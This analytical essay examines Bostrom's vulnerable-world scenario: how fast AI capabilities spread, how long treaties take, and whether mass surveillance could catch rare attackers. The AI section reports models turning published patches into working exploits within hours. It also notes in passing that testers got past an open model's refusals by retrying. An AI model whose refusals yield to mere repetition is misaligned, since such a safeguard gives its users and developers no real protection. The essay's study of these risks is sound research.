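These results partly answer Hanson's challenge by showing that a tool a small group could use is becoming much more capable at a task that used to require experts. But Hanson asked about harm, and the study measured performance on tests. More capable attackers may not do more damage if defenders use the same tools. We also can't infer from a trend in hacking whether individuals are becoming more able to kill large numbers of people.

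### How long AI capabilities take to spread

Some of the few measurements of how long a capability takes to become widely available after it first appears come from AI. Researchers estimate how long *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, take to match *closed* models, which people can use only through the developer. This delay measures the adaptation buffer on which Toner bases her case for preparing before a capability spreads.

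In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured ability with an index that combines many general tests. For each day, researchers took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the average lag at three months.

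Epoch AI used a fairly lenient standard for the four-month figure, counting an open model as having caught up if repeated resampling of the test scores gave it at least a 5 per cent chance of being better. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the average lag grew to six months. The true gap could be longer still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies do not always release their best models. A secret model lengthens the time before a capability spreads, but people who do not know the model exists get no extra warning.

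The UK's AI Security Institute measured how far leading open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in most of 2025.

On AISI's 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested models on longer simulated attacks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On these, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI considers the longer simulations weaker evidence because it used fewer of them and they lacked the active defenders of a well-protected network.

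Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research found that open models lagged the best closed models by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. The length of task that models can handle doubles in about the same time, so open models could manage tasks about half as long. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months in October 2026.

A few months' lag can still leave a large difference in ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that a later open model, Kimi K3, did better than GLM-5.2 in joint British and American tests but was still far behind the American leaders. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest advances AISI had seen.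 AISI warns that its estimate of the lag does not predict how soon open models will match them, because researchers can measure a lag only after the slower model has caught up.

Open models are also cheaper to use. AISI found that, on tasks both models could solve reliably, the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task, while a closed model of similar ability released five months earlier cost $12.50. The testers could get past the open model's occasional refusals by trying again. Models that run on ordinary equipment may take longer to arrive. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of leading models within a year, sooner than the couple of years Toner mentions for a laptop.

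A lag of four to seven months might be enough to repair the most important software, but it would be far too short to build a national surveillance system.

These figures do not apply to other technologies. AISI says its results do not support conclusions even about other AI capabilities. Software can spread around the world as soon as someone posts it, whereas a new laboratory method may require equipment, materials and practice. A discovery like "easy nukes" might have no lag, because the first user would need no more resources than later users.

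### When publication comes just before an attack

Software security also has a real, much less destructive version of the blogger case. When a company publishes a fix for a software flaw, anyone can study the fix to work out what was wrong and attack computers that have not installed it. This used to take expertise that few people had. Anthropic, which develops Claude Mythos Preview, says AI has largely removed that limit.

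Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports tests in which Anthropic gave Mythos patches published after the model's training data ended. Mythos produced its first demonstration of an attack on a Windows flaw in 31 minutes. It then developed eight complete attacks from 21 Windows patches, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. By October, Epoch AI had found that GLM-5.3, an open model, could turn published Firefox patches into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

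Criminals can be almost as quick. Digital Today, citing a Google security report, describes attackers exploiting one flaw 20 hours after its disclosure and another in less than ten hours.

So misuse can follow publication within hours. This makes Bostrom's case more plausible, particularly if AI can also replace expertise in fields where attacks could kill many people. But the examples concern flaws that companies had already identified and, in the tests, repaired. People who install the repair quickly are protected, whereas a black ball might come with no repair. An attacker who uses software also avoids the physical work that a pathogen or a bomb would normally require.

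### What survivors cannot observe

No dangerous discovery has destroyed civilization so far, but this offers limited reassurance because nobody would be here to study one that had. Even if fatal discoveries usually came with little warning, survivors would find mostly longer warnings in their records.

Suppose a thousand civilizations each make one dangerous discovery. Half of them have ten years' warning, and all survive. The other half have a week, and 400 of those 500 are destroyed. Historians in the 600 surviving civilizations would find that 500 had ten years' warning and only 100 had a week. They might conclude that more than 80 per cent of dangerous discoveries come with long warnings, although the true figure is 50 per cent. If every civilization with a week's warning had been destroyed, the survivors would have no record of a short warning.

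Our own history contains even less information, because it comes from one civilization. We can learn from fission and H5N1 how particular technologies developed and how governments responded, but not how much warning a fatal discovery would give. Bostrom attributes our survival so far to luck rather than careful policy. We can't tell whether he is right from our survival alone, because anyone asking the question must have survived, whether through luck or policy.

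Near misses are more informative because people survive to study them, but experts disagree even about well-documented ones. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on Cold War near misses, that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy thought the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war was between a third and a half. But some prominent scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the risk was always very low.

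We can also study societies that did not survive. Bostrom knows of no civilization destroyed by its own inventions, but he says that European ships and weapons could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. These peoples had no part in developing the inventions, and many would have had little or no warning before the ships arrived. Some other local populations may have slowly caused their own decline. Bostrom's example is Easter Island, where, according to the geographer Jared Diamond, people cut down their forests and then suffered environmental collapse. These cases avoid part of the selection problem because outsiders survived to study them, but neither closely resembles a discovery that spreads around the world in a week.

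Evidence from other planets would be better still. In Sotos's model, if *B* new civilizations arose each year and astronomers found *N* that were still communicating, *E* × *P* would have to be less than *B* / *N* on average. Finding many old civilizations would therefore suggest that this kind of danger is usually survivable. Astronomers have found none, which could mean that civilizations destroy themselves quickly, that they rarely arise, or that they exist but remain undetected.

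## How quickly states agree, before and after a danger is proven

Whether a warning comes early enough depends on how long the response takes to build, and for an international measure, much of that time is spent on politics. Past cases give a rough idea of how much. Each has five key dates: when someone first warned governments, when the danger became plain to the public, when states adopted an agreement, when it took legal effect, and when it began to work. An agreement can take legal effect long before it works. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without any inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which had helped to draft it, secretly ran a huge bioweapons programme for most of the next two decades.

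### Nuclear weapons

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August. He urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb and start negotiating international control, because he expected an arms race otherwise. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of these early efforts, reports that Bohr thought he had made an impact on Roosevelt, but had mainly made the president wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. In September, two senior American science officials advised that other countries could catch up within four years. The first Soviet test came just over four years after the first American one.

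The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 proved the danger of atomic weapons to the public, and diplomacy then moved quickly. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. By March 1946 an American committee had finished a detailed plan for international control, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. On 14 June, ten months after Hiroshima, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the commission, officially offering on behalf of the United States to give up the bomb. He told the commission's members that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that a spectacular new danger can make governments seriously consider proposals that would normally look naive.

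The committee thought inspections alone would not be enough, so it proposed an international authority that would own all the uranium and run every dangerous plant. The plants would be spread among several countries so that no country would have a head start if the agreement collapsed. As Los Alamos National Laboratory points out, the scheme relied on openness and cooperation more than on immediate punishment. Baruch added swift punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto, and made a survey of Soviet uranium the first step. The United States would hand over its bombs only at the end. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that all bombs be destroyed within three months of a treaty taking effect, that the veto remain, and that each country punish its own violators.

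The order of the steps was an obstacle. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium deposits, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. But nobody had an order that was safe for both sides. The Americans would lose their main defence against the larger Soviet army if they disarmed first, and the Soviets would show American bombers where to aim if they first opened their territory. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine monitoring that would have given the United States enough information without looking to the Soviet Union like a threat to its existence.

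Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin was fully committed to building his own bomb after August 1945. Many American officials supported control only weakly, since they valued the bomb as a deterrent and expected to keep their lead for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets lacked good enough uranium. In December 1946 ten countries voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the plan had more than enough reasons to fail, though they caution that this is a single case and that historians know less about the Soviet side.

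The United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952. The online essay *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957, with much weaker powers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in March 1970. Members without nuclear weapons had to accept inspections, but the inspectors mostly checked sites that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member, had been running a secret weapons programme. In 1997 the agency approved more intrusive inspections, which countries may choose to accept.

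The treaty therefore took effect more than 24 years after Hiroshima. By then the superpowers had thousands of weapons each, and the treaty mainly restrained other countries. It still seems to have done a lot to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and half a century later only nine do.

### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a hypothesis about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators. They argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but many other producers did much less. In March 1985 states signed a convention in Vienna that committed them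 to research and cooperation but did not require them to cut CFCs.

Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring. States signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. It required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the century.

States reached an agreement 28 months after the discovery of the ozone hole, but 13 years after the first warning. Scientists did not release the measurements that firmly tied the hole to CFCs until after the signing, so governments acted on visible damage while its cause was still in some doubt.

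Several things made agreement easier than it had been for nuclear weapons. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits while it worked on substitutes. American officials estimated that cutting CFCs would prevent enough skin cancers to be worth doing even if other countries did nothing. Treaty members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, which made staying out expensive. Poorer countries got ten extra years and, from 1990, money to help them switch. Members could also tighten the cuts without negotiating a new treaty, and by 1992 they had agreed that rich countries would end nearly all production by 1996.

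Bostrom uses CFCs, which are also powerful greenhouse gases, to show how this could have gone differently. He imagines a world in which industry needed far more of them and their effect on the climate was dramatic but delayed. The same diplomats would then have been asking countries to give up something as useful as coal before most people had seen any damage.

Enforcement of the ban on CFCs has been good but slow. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for about five years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the authorities acted. The ozone layer could tolerate a few years of violations, but a society could not tolerate a similar delay in dealing with a pathogen that kills billions.

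### Pandemics

Experts had warned about pandemics for decades before COVID-19. The danger was clear by March 2020, but members of the World Health Organization (WHO) did not decide to negotiate a new agreement until December 2021. They adopted it on 20 May 2025, after a three-year process that Greenup, Morich and colleagues (2025) call arduous in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*. By then, the United States had announced that it was leaving the WHO and had withdrawn from the talks.

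States finished the agreement in 2025 partly by postponing the hardest question, how to share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that companies develop from them. They left this to an annex. In the resolution adopting the agreement, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2025), the World Health Assembly told a working group to submit the annex to the next annual assembly, in May 2026. The group missed that date. PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic pandemic agreement* (2025) explains that countries cannot sign the agreement until the assembly adopts the annex, and that 60 must then ratify it. The agreement takes effect 30 days after the sixtieth ratification.

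The dispute is about fairness as well as speed. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, rich countries want researchers and companies to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Anonymity would make it very difficult to tell who had used a sequence and owed something in return. Poorer countries could share their data and still be the last to get the vaccine.

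In September 2026 negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush when so much was at stake. Another two weeks of talks ended on 13 November without a final text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target, and Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that three more rounds are planned for January, February and March.

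Even if they succeed, no country will be able to sign the agreement until more than seven years after the pandemic began. The agreement would provide nothing like Bostrom's preventive policing, even when fully in operation. It expressly gives the WHO no power to change national laws or order lockdowns.

The same countries acted faster when they amended an existing treaty, the International Health Regulations. They adopted changes in June 2024, including a new, higher level of alert for pandemics, and these took effect in September 2025. Under the regulations, an amendment binds every member that does not object in time, so the changes did not need approval from 60 parliaments first. But members can opt out by objecting, as the United States did, which is a weakness if every country has to take part.

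### How long build time has been

The table puts the three cases side by side.

| | Nuclear weapons | Ozone | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 1944 | 1974 | Decades before 2020 |
| Public proof | August 1945 | May 1985 | March 2020 |
| Main agreement | July 1968 | September 1987 | May 2025 |
| Legal effect | March 1970 | January 1989 | Not by November 2026 |
| Working controls | Inspections from the 1970s, with serious gaps | Rich countries nearly stopped production by 1996 | None yet |
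| Public proof to legal effect | 24½ years | 3½ years | More than 6½ years |

Five years of clear warning would have been enough time to reach the ozone agreement, but not the other two. These three famous cases are not a random sample, however. The table leaves out dangers on which states never agreed, so an average of the successes would underestimate how long agreement takes. On the other hand, states would have more reason to hurry over a weapon that anybody could make than they had over CFCs.

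States have reached some agreements much faster. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Five months later, states adopted conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and helping each other respond, and the one on reporting took effect in October. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington and Moscow agreed within eight months on a direct communications link. These measures required little of the states that agreed to them. The International Atomic Energy Agency also existed before Chernobyl, and its experts had already written guidelines on both reporting and assistance.

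So a narrow measure that uses an existing institution may take months. A new system that requires states to give up something valuable and accept foreign inspection seems to take several years at best, and may take decades. Worldwide surveillance of individuals would require more of states than any of these agreements did. It would also take years to build, though some of that work could overlap with the negotiations.

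Meanwhile, AI could speed up scientific discovery and so leave governments even further behind, as Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) point out in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*. Companies already know more about their technology than regulators do, pay better and lobby against change. The survey also mentions ways AI might help states cooperate, such as better translation and mechanisms that reward truthful sharing of information. However, negotiators in Geneva still disagree about vaccines even though they already understand each other's positions quite well.

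### What happens in the laboratory

We can't know from history how the ozone talks would have gone if the danger had been less certain. In experiments, researchers can vary the uncertainty and hold everything else fixed, though they do so with students and small sums of money.

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students into groups of six and gave each €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120 by the end, everyone kept what they had left. If it did not, they had a 90 per cent chance of losing it all in some groups, 50 per cent in others and 10 per cent in the rest.

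A student who paid the fair share of €20 was certain to keep €20 if the group succeeded. The last column shows the expected amount left for a student who paid nothing in a group that failed.

| Chance of losing everything | Groups that reached €120 | Expected earnings from paying nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €36 |

The results in the bottom row are easy to understand, since paying was a bad deal. The top row is more worrying, because half the groups failed even though disaster was almost certain and prevention was clearly worth the price. Unlike states, the students could not talk to each other or punish anyone for paying too little. But their task was easier than a treaty negotiation in other ways, since they had equal wealth and a target already worked out for them.

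In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg separated uncertainty about where disaster begins from uncertainty about how bad it will be. Players in groups of ten could announce non-binding targets and pledges. Each player could contribute up to 20 chips, ten costing 10 cents each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each player 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15.

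Most groups avoided the loss when they knew both its size and how many chips they had to contribute to prevent it. They did about as well when the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. But when the number of chips needed could be anywhere from 100 to 200, contributions collapsed and the loss became almost inevitable.

The difference comes from how much one more chip is worth to the player who contributes it. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the group has 149 chips. One more expensive chip costs its owner €1 and saves that player €15, or at least €10 if the size of the loss is uncertain, so it would be foolish to hold back in either case. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200. Within that range, each extra chip reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to its owner. With the 5-cent payment, the player spends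 €1 to gain 20 cents. The ten players together gain €2 from that chip, so the group would benefit if everyone contributed, but each player does better by leaving it to the others.

More generally, if the threshold could lie anywhere in a range *w* chips wide, an expensive chip is worth contributing for selfish reasons when

15 / *w* + 0.05 ≥ 1

which means when *w* is less than about 16. Better science therefore might not help gradually. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 30 would leave every player with a reason to hold back, while narrowing it from 20 to 10 would remove that reason. Barrett and Dannenberg tested narrower ranges in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014) and found such a dividing line. With wide ranges, groups almost always crossed the threshold. With narrow ones, they often managed to avoid it.

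Undiscovered dangers are on the wrong side of that line, because nobody knows how much research in a field is safe, which experiment would produce the black ball, or whether there is one. Arguing about whether it would kill one billion people or three would probably make little difference to negotiations. Identifying the step at which the danger begins, such as building a complete mirror bacterium, would help much more, because governments could then stop short of it and notice if anyone else did not.

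The experiments fit some dangers better than others. Emissions add up, so a group can make up for one member who contributes too little. With a Type-1 danger, one unprotected country might be enough to cause disaster, however much the others do. The ozone agreement worked without a known exact threshold for CFCs because cutting them was cheap and worthwhile for the main producers. A clear threshold matters most when prevention is expensive and each country would rather let others pay.

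### Rivalry and national security

Some governments respond to a technology that endangers everyone by trying to acquire it. Hiroshima led Stalin to accelerate the Soviet bomb project and Britain to restart its own. Nathan Sears, the scholar Hobson and Corry were answering, studied this problem in his doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023). He asked why great powers so often fail at "macrosecuritization" even when the threat is existential. The term means persuading governments to treat something as a threat to all of humanity that justifies extraordinary measures.

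He emphasizes rivalry in his answer. The same technology can threaten humanity and make one country stronger, and when great powers distrust each other, they tend to give more weight to national strength. They may still take extraordinary measures, but they do so to build the weapon before the enemy does. One of his cases, atomic energy in the 1940s, fits this theory well, since the American officials who called the bomb the "winning weapon" already knew it was dangerous.

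If Sears is right, a more frightening discovery will not necessarily bring states together. A discovery that made a first strike safe for the attacker, for example, would give every government more reason both to want a treaty and to fear its rivals.

But rivals can still agree. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1967, in the middle of the Vietnam War, because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. The treaty was ready for signature within a year. Rivals may find it easier to control a technology that would empower terrorists or small states than one that would help one of them defeat the other. This is encouraging for Type-1 dangers, at least if neither great power wants the technology as a weapon.

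Governments also probably don't need to treat a danger as an existential emergency before they will act. They protected the ozone layer with trade rules, subsidies and production schedules, the ordinary tools of environmental policy. Describing ozone loss as an emergency might have brought in the armed forces and the intelligence services, and with them the kind of secrecy that Zaidi and Dafoe think made nuclear control harder.

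### Could a dominant power act faster?

A dominant superpower, which Bostrom mentions but does not recommend, could make in a day a decision that 190 governments would discuss for years.

The United States came closest to this position between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with the atomic bomb. Several American generals favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting one. In 1949, the military analyst George Eliot proposed telling the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attacks on its atomic facilities. Bertrand Russell also called for threatening war, even though he wanted to abolish it.

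The US government did not launch a preventive war against the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe explain that the public was tired of war, and that officials thought they had plenty of time and knew little about the Soviet programme. An attack would also probably have started a general war in which the Soviet army occupied much of Europe. Public support for a preventive war grew appreciably only after 1950, when the Soviet Union had already tested a bomb and the United States was less able to act.

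The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and was not dominant enough to meet Bostrom's condition, so this does not refute him. But it suggests that the condition is very hard to meet. Today no state could impose surveillance on China, Russia and the United States alike, and the years it would take to reach such a position should be counted in the build time. Other states would notice the attempt and might race to develop dangerous weapons to protect themselves.

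A state can also dominate militarily without being able to police individuals. American forces occupied Iraq after 2003 and still could not stop small groups from planting bombs. The US government had justified the invasion largely by claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but investigators found no stockpiles. Outsiders might find a claim about a black ball even harder to check. If the danger is that a great power will attack first, giving one great power command over the others does not obviously make anybody safer.

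The leading powers can use a milder version of the same shortcut through the Security Council. In September 2003 President Bush asked the Council to act against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. In April 2004 it adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every country to pass laws banning terrorists and other non-state groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The resolution was binding at once, without ratification. This is probably the nearest thing to a rapid worldwide law against Type-1 attacks. Acting through the Council saved years of negotiation, but it could not speed up the work inside each country in the same way. When the United Nations reviewed progress in 2022, many countries still lacked some of the required laws and controls.

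### Agreeing before anyone can see the danger

States sometimes act before a disaster. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had stationed one there. In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, before armies had used them in war. Scientists are trying to stop mirror life before anyone creates it, though so far without a treaty.

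In each of these cases somebody could name the thing to be banned, and governments thought they could manage without it. Diplomats proposing a general surveillance system would have neither advantage, because they would be asking for something expensive and intrusive to guard against a technology they could not describe. They might also struggle to explain why the system should be ready in ten years instead of thirty. The ozone case suggests that states will usually do little on a hypothesis alone. A few countries banned some sprays, and eleven years after the first warning, states agreed to a convention that required no cuts.

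A visible danger does not guarantee a quick treaty, since agreement took three and a half years under very good conditions and more than 24 under bad ones. But building surveillance and governance early means starting negotiations when states have the least reason to join them.

A more realistic form of early action may be to keep institutions on standby until opinion changes. The Chernobyl conventions were ready in five months partly because experts had already done the groundwork. If standby institutions could also adopt emergency rules without waiting for every parliament to approve them, a year or two of warning might be enough to close particular laboratories, stop certain sales or share a vaccine.

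## Whether surveillance could stop a rare attacker

Even if states agreed in time and made everyone wear a camera around their neck, the system would still have to find a few thousand people among eight billion and stop them before they acted. Its success would depend on how attackers prepare, how often the system makes mistakes, and how many people could avoid it.

### What interception requires

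Police can stop an attack only if they can observe the preparation, distinguish it from lawful activity, and interrupt it in time.

The tags in Bostrom's Panopticon would reveal much of what people do, including whatever they type. But a flask of dangerous bacteria looks the same on camera as a flask of harmless ones, and someone who hid the materials before the system started may have little left to do in view of the tags. Some tags would also break. If each worked 99.9 per cent of the time, eight million people would be unobserved at any moment, and each person would be unobserved for about nine hours a year.

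Even what a camera records may be ambiguous. In "easy nukes", a glazier carrying glass, a metal ruler and a drill battery has all the materials for a bomb. In biology, much of the equipment used for vaccine research can also be used for weapons work. Often the only difference is what the person intends. People sometimes reveal their intent in what they say or write, but a careful attacker can keep quiet and take a job that explains the purchases.

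Preparation must also last longer than the response. Let *T* be the time between the first act that gives an attacker away and the moment when it is too late to stop the attack. Interception requires

*T* > *d* + *r* + *a*

where *d* is the time the software takes to raise an alarm, *r* is the time an officer takes to review it, and *a* is the time the police take to arrive. If these are one, five and fifteen minutes, *T* must be more than 21 minutes, and pushing a few parts together might take less. The designers could gain time by setting off the alarm earlier, when the attacker first picks up a battery. But at that point he looks like everyone else who has picked up a battery, so the extra time comes at the price of more false alarms.

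Bostrom imagines a "very easy nukes" case in which anyone could make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. A surveillance tag that fails for nine hours a year could miss the whole process. He also imagines a five-person team that needs a year to make a pathogen. This team would be easier to catch because its members have to meet, talk, buy equipment and correct their mistakes. Police who notice them in the third month have nine more months to act. However, informants and suppliers also have a good chance of noticing such a team. Universal surveillance is therefore hardest to replace when a weapon can be made quickly, but it also has the least time to work in those cases.

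### The base-rate problem

Suppose that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people would attack, which is Bostrom's figure of one in a million, and that a surveillance system catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would find 7,920 attackers and miss 80, but it would also flag about 8 million innocent people. Even with such low error rates, only about one in 1,000 alarms would be right, because innocent people outnumber attackers by a million to one.

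In general, if *b* is the share of attackers in the population, *s* the share of attackers the system catches, and *f* the share of innocent people it flags, the number of innocent people flagged per attacker found is

*f* × (1 − *b*) / (*s* × *b*)

Catching more attackers hardly changes the ratio. Raising *s* from 99 to 100 per cent lowers it only from 1,010 to 1,000. To lower it much further, the designers have to reduce *f* or monitor a group in which attackers are more common.

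Bostrom thinks a frightened public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for each plotter. Even that standard would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.01 per cent, ten times lower than in the example, and the authorities would still jail nearly 800,000 innocent people. A milder response would make errors easier to tolerate. In an endnote, Bostrom mentions barring people under weak suspicion from the equipment and materials needed for an attack. Barring eight million people from buying a DNA synthesizer would harm them far less than imprisoning them, but no government could keep suspects away from materials as common as glass and metal.

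The example also assumes that the system judges each person once, whereas a live system would judge everyone continuously. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per day would produce 8 million false alarms every day. If each took ten minutes to review, about 170,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could clear them, and a worldwide system might be able to employ that many. Sending an inspector to each one would be much harder. Keeping the total to 8 million a year would require an average of one false alarm per person every thousand years.

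### When one miss is too many

The harm done by the 80 missed attackers depends on what each can do. If each destroys a building and kills 100 people, 8,000 people die, but civilization survives and the system has prevented 99 per cent of the deaths. If each kills a million people, the toll is 80 million, or about 1 per cent of the world's population, which is well short of Bostrom's 15 per cent. If any one of them can start a pandemic that kills billions, catching the other 7,920 achieves almost nothing.

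If the system has an independent 1 per cent chance of missing each attacker, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10 per cent with ten attackers and 63 per cent with 100. With 8,000, it is practically certain that at least one will. For a 99 per cent chance of stopping all 8,000, the system could miss no more than about one attacker in 800,000. Nobody could confirm such a low miss rate by testing, because 95 per cent confidence would require about 2.4 million staged attacks without a miss.

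Surveillance is therefore much more likely to work while only a few people can use a discovery. If the dangerous technique stays with specialists for several years, a fairly good system might stop the handful of attackers among them, but it would almost certainly fail once everybody had the technique.

### Second checks and shorter lists

A sensible government would not act on a single software alarm, and in Bostrom's scheme an officer reviews it first. Suppose the officer correctly confirms 99 per cent of the attackers the software flags and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the innocent people it flags. Alternatively, the designers could run two checks of the original kind on everyone and respond if either raised an alarm. The table shows the results, first if the two checks err independently and then if they share some errors.

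| Design | Attackers missed | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per attacker found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 80 | 8 million | 1,010 |
| A second check must confirm the alarm | 159 | 80,000 | 10 |
| The same, but a tenth of the false alarms fool both checks | 159 | 872,000 | 111 |
| An alarm from either of two checks is enough | 1 | 16 million | 2,000 |
| The same, but half the missed attackers can evade both checks | 40 | 16 million | 2,000 |

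Requiring confirmation cuts false alarms by 99 per cent but nearly doubles the number of missed attackers. That may be worthwhile if each attacker threatens a building, but terrible if each threatens the world. Accepting either alarm misses fewer attackers but raises more false alarms.

Both designs lose much of their benefit when the checks make the same errors. An officer who watches the same video as the software will also mistake the glazier for an attacker, and an attacker who does the crucial work under a blanket will evade any number of cameras. A second check helps most when it adds new information, as when an inspector visits the glazier and sees the window he is mending. Officers may also grow careless, because someone who has cleared a thousand innocent people in a row will probably expect the next person to be innocent too.

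Watching fewer people reduces the number of false alarms, but not necessarily the number per attacker. If the authorities watch one million people with laboratory skills, and attackers are as rare among them as elsewhere, the original system will still flag about 1,000 innocent people to find one attacker. If there is one attacker in a group of 10,000, perhaps because a terrorist group has placed a member there, the system will flag only about ten innocent people. A watch list is therefore most useful if the people who compile it have some evidence about who is dangerous. The system would also miss any attackers left off the list. If the list left out a tenth of the 8,000 attackers, the system would miss those 800 and another 72 who were on it.

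### What bulk phone records achieved

The United States has tried to find rare attackers in records about nearly everyone. In late 2001, the NSA began collecting phone records in bulk. The records did not include what people said. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) assesses the results in detail. The board is an independent federal agency, and its members read classified documents, questioned the intelligence agencies and watched a demonstration at the NSA.

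Analysts could search the records once one of 22 designated officials had found a reasonable suspicion that a phone number was associated with terrorism. They could then retrieve every number in contact with it, those numbers' contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, a search starting from one number would return about a million. This was attractive because searches were fast, the records covered five years, and analysts might notice links that nobody would have thought to follow.

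After Snowden revealed the programme, the intelligence agencies listed 54 cases in which Section 215 or Section 702 had "contributed to a success story". The board examined each of the twelve that involved Section 215 and sorted them into seven kinds of success, counting some cases under more than one.

| What the phone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
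| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Helped the FBI to rank leads in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Helped to identify an unknown suspect | 1, arguably |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Led directly to the discovery of a plot | 0 |
| Contributed directly to the disruption of a plot | 0 |

The one previously unknown suspect had sent money to a foreign terrorist organization and was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway. The board knew of no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome. It cautioned that intelligence is cumulative, so a tool can be useful without supplying the decisive clue. This is a fair defence of a tool for investigators, but a system meant to stop a black ball must succeed at the last four tasks in the table,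 and the phone records produced at most one doubtful success at those tasks.

### How terrorism cases begin

*Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, a January 2014 report by the Washington think tank New America, examines how investigators first learned of 225 people whom al-Qaeda or similar groups had recruited or inspired and whom American authorities had charged with terrorism since September 2001. Informants, tips from local communities and targeted intelligence operations started most of the investigations. Bulk phone records played an identifiable part in starting at most 1.8 per cent of the cases, or about four. Surveillance under Section 702 accounted for 4.4 per cent, and NSA surveillance under an unidentified authority for 1.3 per cent.

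Public records do not show what started the investigations of another 62 people, or 28 per cent. If NSA surveillance had started all of those investigations too, its share would rise from about 8 to 35 per cent, which is substantial but still a minority.

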